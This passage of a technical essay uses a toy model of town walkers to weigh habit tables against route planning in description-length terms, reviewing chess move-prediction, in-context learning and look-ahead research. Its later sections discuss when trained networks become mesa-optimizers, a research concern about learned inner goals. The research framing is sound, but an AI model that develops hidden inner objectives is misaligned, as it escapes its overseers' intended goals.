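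Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to predict the human players' next five moves. Overall, ROTE was about as accurate as these observers. It did better on some repetitive tasks, while the observers did better on goal-directed tasks and on the clockwise patrol. The observers had an advantage because they saw three complete examples of each behaviour before they started.

Jha and colleagues also varied how strictly the programs had to follow a fixed set of states and transitions, like the program of a vending machine. Strict programs predicted the scripted agents about as well as looser ones did. Looser programs predicted people better, and in the household simulator strict programs did much worse than open-ended code. They see this as a range from automatic to goal-directed behaviour and suggest that inverse planning may suit the goal-directed end.

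A predictor can therefore use different descriptions for different agents. Suppose 50 of the town's walkers follow routines that take 40 bits each to describe, and the other 50 plan routes to different destinations. The routines take 2,000 bits, the planner and destinations take 1,932, and marking which description applies takes one bit per walker, or 100 in all. The total is 4,032 bits, compared with 12,100 if the predictor uses habit tables for the walkers who plan. The planner saves bits once at least nine walkers plan, however many others follow routines.

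### Whether search helps to predict chess players

Chess is a better test with real people because players use both habit and calculation. Researchers have millions of recorded games and ratings of each player's strength, so they can train a network to predict human moves and then check whether adding a search over future moves improves the predictions.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2020) describes networks called Maia, which were trained to predict human chess moves using games by players of different ratings, from 1100 to 1900. Maia predicted between 46 per cent and just over 52 per cent of moves, depending on the players. Its worst result was as good as the best result of Stockfish and Leela, strong chess programs which are designed to find good moves rather than predict human ones. Adding a small search with ten simulated lines of play tended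 to make Maia's predictions worse.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used the same networks and reached the opposite conclusion. Their search examined 50 lines of play. At each step, it chose a move by adding an estimate of the move's value to a bonus for moves that Maia considered likely. With a large bonus, the search stays close to the network's predictions, and with a small one it mostly looks for the strongest move. The percentages of moves predicted correctly were:

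| Player rating | Network alone | Best search | Search with a very small bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |

The best search used a smaller bonus for the strongest players than for the others. The two studies may disagree because their settings differed, since a search that gives too little weight to human habits makes the predictions worse. In Go, Jacob and colleagues found that a network trained on professional games predicted 57.8 per cent of moves without search and 58.5 per cent with it. KataGo, a strong Go program that had not learned from those games, matched only 35 to 43 per cent.

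Search helped most with stronger players, as we would expect if they plan further ahead. It also tended to help more in slower games. For players rated around 1900, the gain rose from 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games to 2.2 in games with 15 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move. For players rated around 1500, it rose from 0.2 to 0.7. The figures for slow games are uncertain because there were fewer slow games, but the pattern suggests that people rely more on planning when they have time to think.

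We can roughly convert these gains into bits. The average logarithmic loss per move fell from 1.440 to 1.418 for players rated 1900 and from 1.476 to 1.465 for those rated 1500. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, search saves about 0.032 bits per move for the stronger group and 0.016 for the weaker one. A search routine of 1,420 bits, the size we assumed in the town, would save more bits than it takes to describe after about 45,000 moves by the stronger players or 90,000 by the weaker ones. Each Maia network learned from about 10 million games, so even these small savings would be enough to make up for the routine's length. But search runs the network many times per prediction instead of once.

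In these chess models, the network's learned habits supply most of the prediction and the search makes small corrections, whereas in the town the planner supplied the general rule and habits were the exceptions. The network may also search internally, so the gain from adding a search could understate how much planning matters.

Search may add less when the network is better. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces a model called Allie, which predicted 55.7 per cent of moves without search and 55.9 per cent with it (both ±0.1 points). A version of Maia predicted 51.6 per cent of the same moves, so the better network improved prediction far more than search did.

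*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) predicts moves without any planning. It divides players into seven skill groups and trains an *n-gram model* for each, which predicts the next move from the few moves before it. This resembles a shared library of habits, with one set for each level of skill. Choosing the right group improved accuracy by up to 39.1 per cent over the paper's benchmark. Accuracy fell around the 50th half-move, in the middle of the game, when players have usually left familiar openings.

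## More agents or more data on each agent

More data can come from more agents or from more observations of the same agents. In the town, more walkers with new destinations favour the shared planner, because each new destination takes 6.64 bits and each new habit table takes 200. More turns by the same walkers favour habit tables if the planner predicts those walkers imperfectly, because the number of extra bits needed to correct its predictions grows with every turn, while a table's length stays fixed.

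Suppose the planner needs 0.05 bits more than a walker's own habit table to encode an average turn. A walker who surprises the planner about once in 215 turns produces a misfit of roughly this size. For 100,000 recorded turns, the totals in bits are:

| Walkers | Turns per walker | Separate habit tables | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 6,666 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 7,264 |

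The planner's misfit depends only on the total number of turns, so it is 5,000 bits in both rows, while the habit tables' total depends only on the number of walkers. For the same amount of data, habit tables therefore take fewer bits with ten walkers, and the planner takes fewer with a hundred.

### When habits overtake the planner

For N walkers who make n turns each, the planner takes fewer bits than separate tables as long as

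n < (193.36 − 1,600 / N) / 0.05.

The first number in the brackets is how many bits the planner saves on each walker, and the second is each walker's share of the planner and map. With 10 walkers, the planner takes fewer bits than separate habits for up to 667 turns per walker, and with 100 walkers, for up to about 3,550. With very many walkers, the shared part becomes negligible, and the limit is 193.36 / 0.05, or about 3,870 turns. Someone who makes ten turns a day reaches that limit in a little over a year.

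This limit falls from about 19,300 turns when the misfit is 0.01 bits per turn to 387 turns when it is 0.5 bits per turn.

The calculation assumes that the predictor must choose between a planner and a full table. It can also keep the planner and add exceptions. Suppose each walker's misfit comes from habits at ten crossings. At 8.23 bits each, the ten exceptions take 82 bits and remove the misfit. The bits per walker, leaving out the shared 1,600, are then:

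| Turns per walker | Habit table | Planner alone | Planner with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 12 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 57 | 89 |
| 3,870 | 200 | 200 | 89 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 507 | 89 |

After about 1,650 turns, the exceptions save more bits than they take to describe, and the planner with exceptions stays shorter than either alternative however long the record becomes. The predictor doesn't have to add all ten exceptions at once and can start with the crossings that the walker uses most.

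Habit tables start to take fewer bits than the planner at 3,870 turns only for a walker who departs from the planner at 24 or more crossings, the point at which storing exceptions this way stops saving bits. For other walkers, the planner remains the shorter description as the record grows, but it includes more detail about each walker.

With the misfit above, a single unexpected turn takes about 9.3 bits to encode, slightly more than storing an exception. But if the turn was only a slip, the stored exception would cause further errors.

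### Learning about a new walker

A predictor that has learned the planner still has no data on a new walker. It can learn the walker's habits one crossing at a time or try to infer the walker's destination.

Learning a table crossing by crossing takes 2 bits at each new crossing, because any of the four moves is possible. A walk of seven turns takes 14 bits and helps little in predicting a walk from another part of town. The total reaches 200 bits once the walker has passed every crossing. It is higher if the predictor doesn't assume that people make the same move each time they reach a crossing. With Laplace's rule for four outcomes, ten identical moves at one crossing take 8.2 bits instead of 2.

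To infer the destination, the predictor starts by giving each of the 100 crossings a probability of 1/100. It then gives each possible turn the combined probability of the destinations that require it. If the first turn leaves 40 possible destinations, encoding it takes log₂(100/40) = 1.32 bits. If the second turn leaves 20, it takes 1 more bit. When only one destination remains, the total reaches its maximum of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, which is the prequential code length for learning a goal. Even with a misfit of 0.05 bits per turn, inferring the goal takes fewer bits from the fourth new crossing onwards.

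A library of habits can identify a familiar walker even faster. If it holds tables for five destinations and the new walker is heading to one of them, finding the right table takes only 2.32 bits. But if the walker is going anywhere else, the predictor has to learn the walker's habits crossing by crossing. Averaged over many new walkers with long records, an existing library predicts better than an existing planner only if fewer than about 1 in 46 of those walkers have an unfamiliar destination.

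So a stored list works better than a general method for familiar cases but worse for new ones. Researchers have studied a similar trade-off in *in-context learning*, where a trained network adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights.

### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers on simple prediction tasks, each with a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network received up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs and a target. The target was the sum of the inputs weighted by w, plus noise. The network had to predict each target from the examples before it.

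The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training and compared the network with two ideal predictors. The first stores every training task and averages over them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples, which is the best possible method on the training tasks. The second is *ridge regression*, a standard method that allows w to be any list of numbers but penalizes large values, and it is the best predictor for new tasks.

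With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the stored list and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, even though it then predicted the training tasks less well than it could have.

Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of sequences per task without adding tasks. Up to a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra data pushed the network towards the stored list. Above the threshold, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though one would expect more data on the same tasks to favour the stored list every time.

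At the lower end of that range, the standard training run of 128 million sequences contained about 7,800 per task, so a lack of data on individual tasks seems an unlikely explanation. The network might also have stored a blurred version of the list. The researchers tested this by replacing each stored task with a cloud of similar tasks and choosing the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than the blurred list.

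The threshold was about 2¹⁴ tasks when each task had eight hidden numbers, 2¹⁵ with 16, and 2¹⁶ with 32. This increase is modest compared with the number of training tasks needed to cover all the possibilities, which grows exponentially. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. A smaller network had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹².

Raventós and colleagues called the result "non-Bayesian" because a Bayesian predictor given the training tasks would use the list. They didn't explain why a network would learn a method that does worse on its training data.

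### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offered an explanation in terms of description length. They called the stored list a *memorizing predictor* and the method that works for any task a *generalizing predictor*, and compared them in three settings:

- In the urn setting, each task is an urn with a fixed mixture of, for example, eight types of ball, and the network predicts the next ball drawn. The memorizing predictor works out which of the training urns the balls probably came from. The generalizing predictor counts the balls of each type and adds one, as in Laplace's rule.
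- The regression setting is much like the one that Raventós and colleagues used.
- In the classification setting, the network reads a series of noisy items with labels, followed by a new noisy copy of one of them, and predicts its label. The memorizing predictor remembers the labels of all the training items and ignores the series. The generalizing predictor finds similar items in the series and copies their labels.

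They trained small Transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks and saved copies of each network throughout training. They then scored each copy from 0 (its predictions match the generalizing predictor) to 1 (they match the memorizing predictor). In all three settings, networks trained on few tasks ended up near 1 and networks trained on many tasks ended up near 0. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks first came close to the generalizing predictor and later moved towards the memorizing one.

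To explain this pattern, Wurgaft and colleagues treated training as a comparison of two hypotheses. A hypothesis gains probability by predicting the data well and loses probability by being complex. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here N is the number of training steps, not the number of agents. The other terms are:

- ΔL is the average loss of the generalizing predictor on the training tasks minus that of the memorizing predictor. It is nearly always positive, because the list fits the training tasks better.
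- γ × N^(1−α) is the effective amount of evidence. A network's loss typically falls as a power of training time, with exponent α, so later steps teach it less than earlier ones. If α is 0.5, four times as much training provides only twice as much evidence. The constant γ sets the scale.
- K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorizing and generalizing predictors in bits. K_M grows with the number of tasks, because the list gets longer, while K_G stays the same.
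- β converts a description length into the penalty that the network actually applies. If β is below 1, the network penalizes long descriptions much less than a two-part code does. The factor ln 2 converts bits into the units of the natural logarithm.

The formula converts η into a probability of memorizing, e^η / (1 + e^η). The predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, where the weights are this probability and one minus this probability.

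If α is 0 and β and γ are both 1, this becomes the comparison between two-part codes that gave the limit of about 3,870 turns in the town.

Nobody can compute K_M and K_G exactly, so the researchers estimated them by compression. They wrote each predictor as a short program, added any stored data it needed, ran four standard compressors and took the smallest result. They calculated ΔL directly from the two predictors, and estimated only α, β and γ by fitting the formula to the networks' outputs. For each combination of setting and network, they fitted the formula on 80 per cent of the training times and task numbers and tested it on the other 20 per cent.

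Across 72 such combinations, with 11 training runs in each, the formula closely matched the networks' predictions. The average R² was 0.97 for regression, the average rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 for classification. The researchers did not use the networks' measured positions between the two predictors to fit the formula, but its probability of memorizing still correlated with those positions at 0.98 or higher.

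These results are impressive for three parameters, but the formula doesn't apply to early training, before either predictor describes the network well. In three of the classification conditions, the compression-based complexity estimates were about the same for memorizing a few items and copying from the series, but the networks clearly preferred memorizing. The researchers dealt with this by multiplying the generalizing program's length by five.

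The fit also suggests that a two-part code's bit count doesn't accurately predict what real networks learn. Without β, the formula penalized complexity far too heavily, and without α, it predicted that networks would memorize much too soon. So even if the planner saves 193 bits per walker, we can't assume that training favours it that strongly.

### From general to memorized solutions

The formula also explains why a network might learn a general method and later abandon it. Early in training there is little evidence, so the generalizing predictor is favored because it is simpler. As training continues, the evidence for the memorizing predictor grows while its complexity penalty stays fixed, so the evidence can eventually outweigh the penalty.

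The switch happens when the two terms are equal. Solving for the training time gives

N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks increases N* by making the list longer, which raises the top of the fraction. It also makes the list less useful, because a list that covers nearly every possible task gives nearly the same predictions as the general method, so ΔL shrinks. The exponent magnifies both effects. If α is 0.5, doubling the fraction makes the switch take four times as long. If ΔL gets close enough to zero, the network may keep generalizing however long training continues.

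Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with urns. 100,000 training steps were enough for up to 128 urns, but they trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. The time to the switch grew faster than the number of urns, as the formula predicts. The last two switches they observed didn't fit the predicted curve well, apparently because the networks' progress towards memorizing slowed in very long runs.

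Wurgaft and colleagues also disputed the idea that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the general method, ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor during training, but approached the memorizing predictor faster. Raventós and colleagues had based their claim on the distance to ridge regression alone. That distance was shrinking in both sets of measurements, so the measurements are compatible. The two groups disagree about what would happen after much longer training. Wurgaft and colleagues think the networks would probably start to move away from ridge regression eventually, but their runs were too short to show it.

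In the town, ΔL doesn't shrink in this way. A habit table predicts better than the planner because it records each walker's personal habits, which help prediction as much with a thousand walkers as with ten. As walkers are added, the number of turns per walker at which tables overtake the planner therefore levels off at about 3,870 instead of growing without limit.

Network width also affects the switch. Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the layers that process each position in the sequence separately, and wider networks memorized more. The formula could fit this with a smaller β, which fell roughly exponentially as the width increased. A small change in β can greatly reduce the penalty on a long list. With illustrative values, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would cut K^β from 316 to 100 for a list that takes 100,000 bits to describe. The fitted β describes the effect of width but doesn't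 explain why a wider network would penalize complexity less.

### Competition between circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that how quickly a network can learn each method matters, in addition to the method's loss and complexity.

They trained two-layer Transformers on sequences from a fixed set of *Markov chains*, each with ten states and a table of probabilities for which state follows which. A network can predict the next state from what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. It can also recognize which training chain produced the sequence and retrieve that chain's probabilities from its own weights. Recognizing a known chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating a new table, just as an index of five habit tables identifies a familiar walker faster than a planner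 does.

Gibson and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each method. In the memorizing circuit, the network averages information about neighbouring states into a single vector that identifies the chain. When the researchers inserted the vector from one chain's sequence while the network was processing a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain's probabilities.

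With more than about 94 chains, the networks learned the general method for pairs of states before they memorized, but with fewer they memorized without learning it first. In 64 runs with exactly 94 chains, some networks learned the general method early and others still hadn't learned it after 50,000 steps.

The researchers then changed the learning speeds. Slowing the general circuit roughly doubled the threshold of 94. Giving the network the identity of the chain, which makes memorizing easier to learn, raised the threshold about tenfold. The first change altered only the size of the learning steps for part of the general circuit. It left the network's architecture and the loss of each method unchanged, so a comparison of loss and description length can't explain the shift. A network may memorize because the memorizing circuit starts to work first and leaves little for the general circuit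 to learn.

Above 94 chains, networks that had learned the general method later switched to memorizing, as expected from the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues. The delay grew steeply with the number of chains. By extrapolating it, Gibson and colleagues estimated that the switch would never happen beyond about 7,000 chains. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains memorized, gave about 5,000. Gibson and colleagues attribute this limit to the network's capacity, whereas under the formula, networks eventually memorize if doing so lowers the loss even slightly. Since the limit is an extrapolation, these experiments can't rule out a very late switch.

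*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) calculates some of these effects in simplified models. It varies the number of tasks and the number of training sequences separately, and compares the errors of two one-layer networks on familiar and new tasks. One network expands each input into a large, fixed set of features before combining the examples. The other combines the raw inputs and then applies a single learned curve, so it has far fewer weights to learn. The smaller network usually reached a low error with fewer training sequences. The larger one could do better on familiar tasks when there were few tasks and plenty of sequences. This fits the pattern in the town, where long descriptions of individuals are worthwhile only with few individuals and long records. The calculations use a method from physics that isn't mathematically rigorous, but the results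 closely matched the paper's simulations.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, derive an exact formula for how the weights of another one-layer network change during training. The training data determine a set of independent directions in which the weights can change, each at its own speed. The formula also gives the training and test errors at any point in training. The result supports the view that the timing of learning matters. But every training example comes from a different task, so adding data always adds tasks, and the model can't be used to study the effect of more data on each task.

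### A list of tasks is not a set of habits

These experiments all compare a stored list of tasks with a general method for inferring tasks, rather than habits with planning. The memorizing predictor is often quite unlike a library of habits.

In the regression experiments, both predictors are built to model each target as a weighted sum of the inputs. They differ only in which weights they allow. The closest equivalent in the town is a pair of predictors that both contain the planner, where one allows only previously observed destinations and the other allows all 100.

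Storing such a list of G destinations takes G × 6.64 bits and saves log₂(100 / G) bits per walker. With 5 destinations, the list saves more bits than it takes once there are 8 walkers. With 50 destinations this requires about 330 walkers, and with 90 about 3,930. A list of all 100 never saves any bits. A more efficient code for the list would lower these numbers of walkers, but they would still rise with the number of destinations. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in Transformers. The predictor here uses the planner in every case, so a network that switches from a general method to a memorized one may be narrowing its list of possible goals rather than replacing a planner with habits.

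The Markov chains are closer to habit tables, since each one lists what happens after every state. But the general method that Gibson and colleagues found is equivalent to learning a new walker's table one crossing at a time, which takes up to 200 bits in the town. It is the best general method for these chains because the researchers generated their probabilities at random, so the chains share no goals or map that would allow a shorter description. Walkers who plan do share these. To find out whether a network uses them, researchers could train it on walkers with some of the town's destinations and test it on walkers with the others. A library of habits would have to learn the new routes crossing by crossing, while a planner or a goal-conditioned heuristic could predict most of them after a few turns. Closing a street would then help distinguish the planner from the heuristic, if the network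 could see that the street was closed.

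## Model capacity and running time

A short description is useful to a predictor only if the predictor has room to store it and time to run it. A network's fixed number of parameters limits its *storage*, and therefore how many habits it can hold. The network also has a limited number of *serial steps*, operations that each need the result of the one before. Looking up a walker's habit takes a step or two, but planning a route can take many.

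A simple planner for the town works outwards from the destination. It labels the destination 0, the crossings one move away 1, those two moves away 2, and so on. The walker then moves to a neighbouring crossing with a smaller number. The planner can label many crossings at once, but it can't find those at distance 2 before those at distance 1. If the longest trip in the town takes 30 moves, the planner needs 30 serial steps.

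For 100 walkers with 100 destinations, habit tables take 20,000 bits, the heuristic with its corrections for walls takes 3,264, and the planner takes 2,264. The table shows which of these three descriptions a predictor can use.

| Storage | Serial steps | Accurate descriptions it can use | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 bits | 3 | none | none |
| 2,500 bits | 50 | planner | planner |
| 25,000 bits | 3 | heuristic, habit tables | heuristic |
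| 25,000 bits | 50 | planner, heuristic, habit tables | planner |

With 2,500 bits and 3 steps, the predictor can store the heuristic's rule and all the destinations in 764 bits. The remaining space holds corrections for 69 destinations, so the predictor gets some turns wrong for walkers heading to the other 31. With 25,000 bits, it has room to memorize every walker's table, although doing so is never the shortest choice here.

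### Room to memorize

Hubinger and colleagues think that capacity has two opposite effects. Training a larger model can produce a wider range of algorithms, so it is more likely to find one that searches. But a model's size also limits how complex a policy it can represent. Training a small model for performance therefore favours compressed policies, which perform better within that limit. In the town, a predictor with 2,500 bits of storage can describe all the walkers accurately only by planning.

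A large model has less need to compress, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more. But Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019) in *Inductive biases stick around*, infers that among models large enough to fit their training data perfectly, the larger ones are simpler. He bases this on *double descent*, in which the error on new data may first fall as networks trained on the same data get larger, then rise around the size at which a network can just fit all the training data, and then fall again. Beyond that size, larger networks can't fit the training data any better, so he attributes their better generalization to simplicity. He doesn't think their weights have a shorter description as they stand, since weights contain a lot of noise, but he suspects that they would if we could ignore the noise.

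Several replies to the post disagree. Rohin Shah doubts that double descent occurs in most realistic settings, and expects powerful AI systems to be too small to fit all their data anyway. Another reply points out that the effect disappears if training ends once performance on held-out data stops improving. John Maxwell objects that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe. For example, rounding a network's weights shortens its description without making the network smoother. If training favours smooth functions, a large predictor could generalize well without finding a short description such as a planner.

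### Loops in a network

Repeating a step 30 times takes hardly more program code than doing it once. A feed-forward network, however, needs 30 copies of the step in successive layers, because information passes through each layer once and each layer has its own weights.

Suppose the repeated step accounts for 400 of the 1,420 bits in the town's planning procedure. With 30 copies, the planner and map take

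180 + 1,020 + 30 × 400 = 13,200 bits,

instead of 1,600. The planner then needs 69 destinations to break even with habit tables, instead of 9. If the town had more walls and the longest trip took 50 moves, the planner and map would take 21,200 bits. That is more than a library of tables for all 100 destinations, so the planner could never be the shorter description.

A code could use very few bits to describe the later layers as "the same as the first". The planner's Kolmogorov complexity therefore stays low, but the network still needs parameters for each copy. Gradient descent also has to learn each copy separately, because nothing in the architecture makes the layers match. Learning the copies may be easier in the town than in other problems, since each working copy lets the planner handle trips that are one move longer.

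A recurrent network stores a loop once because it applies the same weights at every step and feeds each step's result into the next. According to one reply in the online discussion *three questions about mesa optimizers*, it is odd to imagine a feed-forward network running a loop layer by layer with separate weights, and more natural for a recurrent network to run one. According to another reply, learned search should be more compact and more accurate than a lookup table if the architecture is capable enough, as with a neural Turing machine, a network with a separate memory that it can read and write.

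Hubinger and colleagues also think recurrent networks and neural Turing machines are more likely to become mesa-optimizers, because they allow a wider range of computations. They list weight-sharing among the architectural constraints that penalize complexity. In the town, sharing weights between layers removes 29 of the 30 copies and brings the planner back to 1,600 bits.

A transformer layer applies the same weights at every position in a sequence, so if each crossing has its own position, the layer can update all 100 crossings in parallel with one copy of the rule. But the next step still needs another layer with its own weights.

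A wide network can make up for some missing depth by keeping track of the distance between every pair of crossings, not only to one destination. Once it has found all the routes of up to 4 moves, it can join them in pairs to find all the routes of up to 8. Five doublings take it from single moves to routes of 32 moves, enough for every trip in the town. However, each doubling tries 100 possible midpoints for each of 10,000 pairs of crossings, which takes a million sums, while a step of the simple planner needs only about 400 comparisons.

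*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, an online essay, argues that limits like these make search unlikely in trained networks. It describes training as choosing the best parameters for a computation with, for example, 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Under these limits, search takes up computation that the network could have used for a better direct policy. The essay makes an exception for problems with few regularities, such as random mazes, where no shortcut works as well as search. A reader replied that a network could learn heuristics for what usually works and use them to search more efficiently. Both the essay and the reply are speculative, but researchers have since examined the question in chess.

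### Chess without explicit search

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues showed in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) that such a network can play very well, but they didn't examine how it does so.

Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million online games and used the chess program Stockfish to estimate the probability of winning after each legal move. Stockfish searched for up to 50 milliseconds per move, so the 15.3 billion estimates took about 8,864 days of single-processor computing time. The researchers then trained Transformers to predict these estimates directly, which is amortization in the machine-learning sense. To play, they ran the network on each legal move and chose the move with the highest predicted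 value.

The largest network had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. People also tend to resign when they are losing, while programs play on, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for Stockfish.

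The network can't have done this by looking up positions, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. It also doesn't have room to store a complete list of the estimates. Each estimate falls into one of 128 ranges, so a plain list would take 7 bits per estimate, or about 107 billion bits in total. At 16 bits per parameter, the network can hold 4.3 billion bits.

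When Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on only 10,000 games, those with 7 million or more parameters started to overfit, fitting the training positions at the expense of new ones. This stopped happening with 100,000 games.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same, so the deeper networks were narrower. This comes close to varying serial computation with storage held constant. The results for small networks were:

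| Layers | Puzzles solved | Moves that matched Stockfish's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

Between 2 and 16 layers, the share of puzzles solved rose by about 27 percentage points, while agreement with Stockfish on ordinary positions rose by only 10. We would expect this if puzzles depend more on what happens several moves later. The drop at 4 layers shows that the relationship isn't smooth, and going from 16 to 32 layers didn't help. The network's design also matters. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes Transformers adapted to chess. Ruoss and colleagues say these play better than their own networks of similar size and use less computation.

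Search still improves play considerably. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, the policy network of the chess program Leela had a rating of 2292 on its own, while the full program, with 400 simulated lines of play per move, reached 2858.

A network can also learn the value of each move without following a plan. Its only input is the current position, and it scores all very strong moves about equally. In one game it could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. On the next turn, it might switch to yet another winning line. Ruoss and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to finish won games, and they added a check by Stockfish to prevent this.

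### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network trained on the results of search may have learned to do some of the search itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in the policy network of the chess program Leela. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it learned to predict the results of searches by an earlier version of the program. It represents each square of the board separately, so the researchers could look for information about a future move in the representations of the squares involved.

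They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a second move, which the paper calls the third move because it counts both sides' moves. Jenner and colleagues found three kinds of evidence that the network considers the third move before choosing the first:

- They changed a detail of the position and copied the resulting activations for one square at a time into the network's processing of the original position. Replacing the activations for the square where the third move would end had a large effect. In one layer, this reduced the correct first move's probability by as much as a fall from 50 to 13 per cent, on average. Most other squares mattered much less.
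- One part of the network often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Blocking this single connection had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- A simple classifier could read the third move's destination square from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of classifier managed only 15 per cent on an untrained network.

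Jenner and colleagues showed that the network looks ahead, but a planner also has to compare courses of action. They followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares it with others. They also selected difficult puzzles, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested directly whether a network compares alternative lines of play. He used 609 puzzles with such alternatives and interfered with the squares that mattered to one line. The network often switched to the other line, as we would expect if it had considered both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to detect and seemed close to the network's limit. The part of the network that passes information back from the third move also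 helped with these later moves, so the network may reuse some components at different depths. How much it looked ahead varied greatly with the type of position.

Even when look-ahead works, it doesn't always determine the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move the same network would choose after each layer. The resulting player's rating rose from 351 with no layers to 993 after six, then only to 1,117 after twelve, and reached 2,268 after all fifteen. More serial computation helps, although the early layers may contain information the output stage can't yet use.

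In many puzzles, the network ranked the right move first after some middle layer but not after the final layer. Using selection rules similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The signs of look-ahead also appeared in the forgotten puzzles. The final layers seem to have replaced the right move with a safer one, since 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers shifted the network's activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

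Leela's network contains both look-ahead and heuristics, and the heuristics sometimes override the look-ahead. A predictor of walkers could likewise work out a route and still predict a habitual turn. If we found a planner inside it, we wouldn't know from that how much of its accuracy comes from planning, or how many bits it also uses to store habits.

### Working memory

A network also needs working memory for intermediate results. The simple planner stores a distance for each of the 100 crossings, which takes about 5 bits each, or 500 bits in all. A network with less working memory than that could hold the planner itself but couldn't run it in this form.

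*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) compared in-context learning across several architectures. It found that the size of a network's working memory, which the paper calls the *state*, was the strongest predictor of how well the network could learn new tasks in general. The paper attributes this to the state having to hold everything the network has learned about the task so far.

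A simple recurrent network's state is a single list of numbers, while a Transformer's state grows with the size of its vectors, the number of layers and the length of the sequence. With vectors of 512 numbers, 12 layers and 1,000 words of input, a Transformer's state has on the order of 6 million numbers, compared with 512 for a simple recurrent network of the same width. Recurrent networks can store a loop compactly, but they may have little room for its results.

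As the number of training tasks increased, the networks went from memorizing tasks to identifying which known task they were facing, and then to learning new tasks in general. In the town too, identifying a known habit table needs far less memory than learning a new one. The experiments tested learning from examples, not planning, so they support only the general point that a method may need working memory as well as storage.

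### Planning in written reasoning

A language model produces text one word (or part of a word) at a time. Each word takes one pass through the network and becomes part of the input for the next pass. If the model writes out intermediate reasoning before answering, later passes can use the results of earlier ones. A model with 16 layers that writes 1,000 words can therefore pass a result through up to 16,000 layers in sequence.

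A model too shallow to plan a 30-move trip in one pass can plan it in writing by listing crossings with their distances from the destination. It starts with the destination at distance 0. For each new entry, it finds the earliest crossing on the list that still has an unlisted neighbour within one open move, and adds that neighbour with a distance one greater than that crossing's. The list has at most 100 entries, and each takes a short calculation. Once the list is complete, the model can read off the walker's next turn.

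Writing out intermediate results also solves the problem of storing loops. The network uses the same weights for each entry, so it needs only one copy of the rule, and the text serves as memory. Hubinger and colleagues expected a model that can save and recall intermediate results to be more likely to become a mesa-optimizer, because it has more time to finish a computation. They had networks with internal memory in mind, but written notes also let a model save and recall results.

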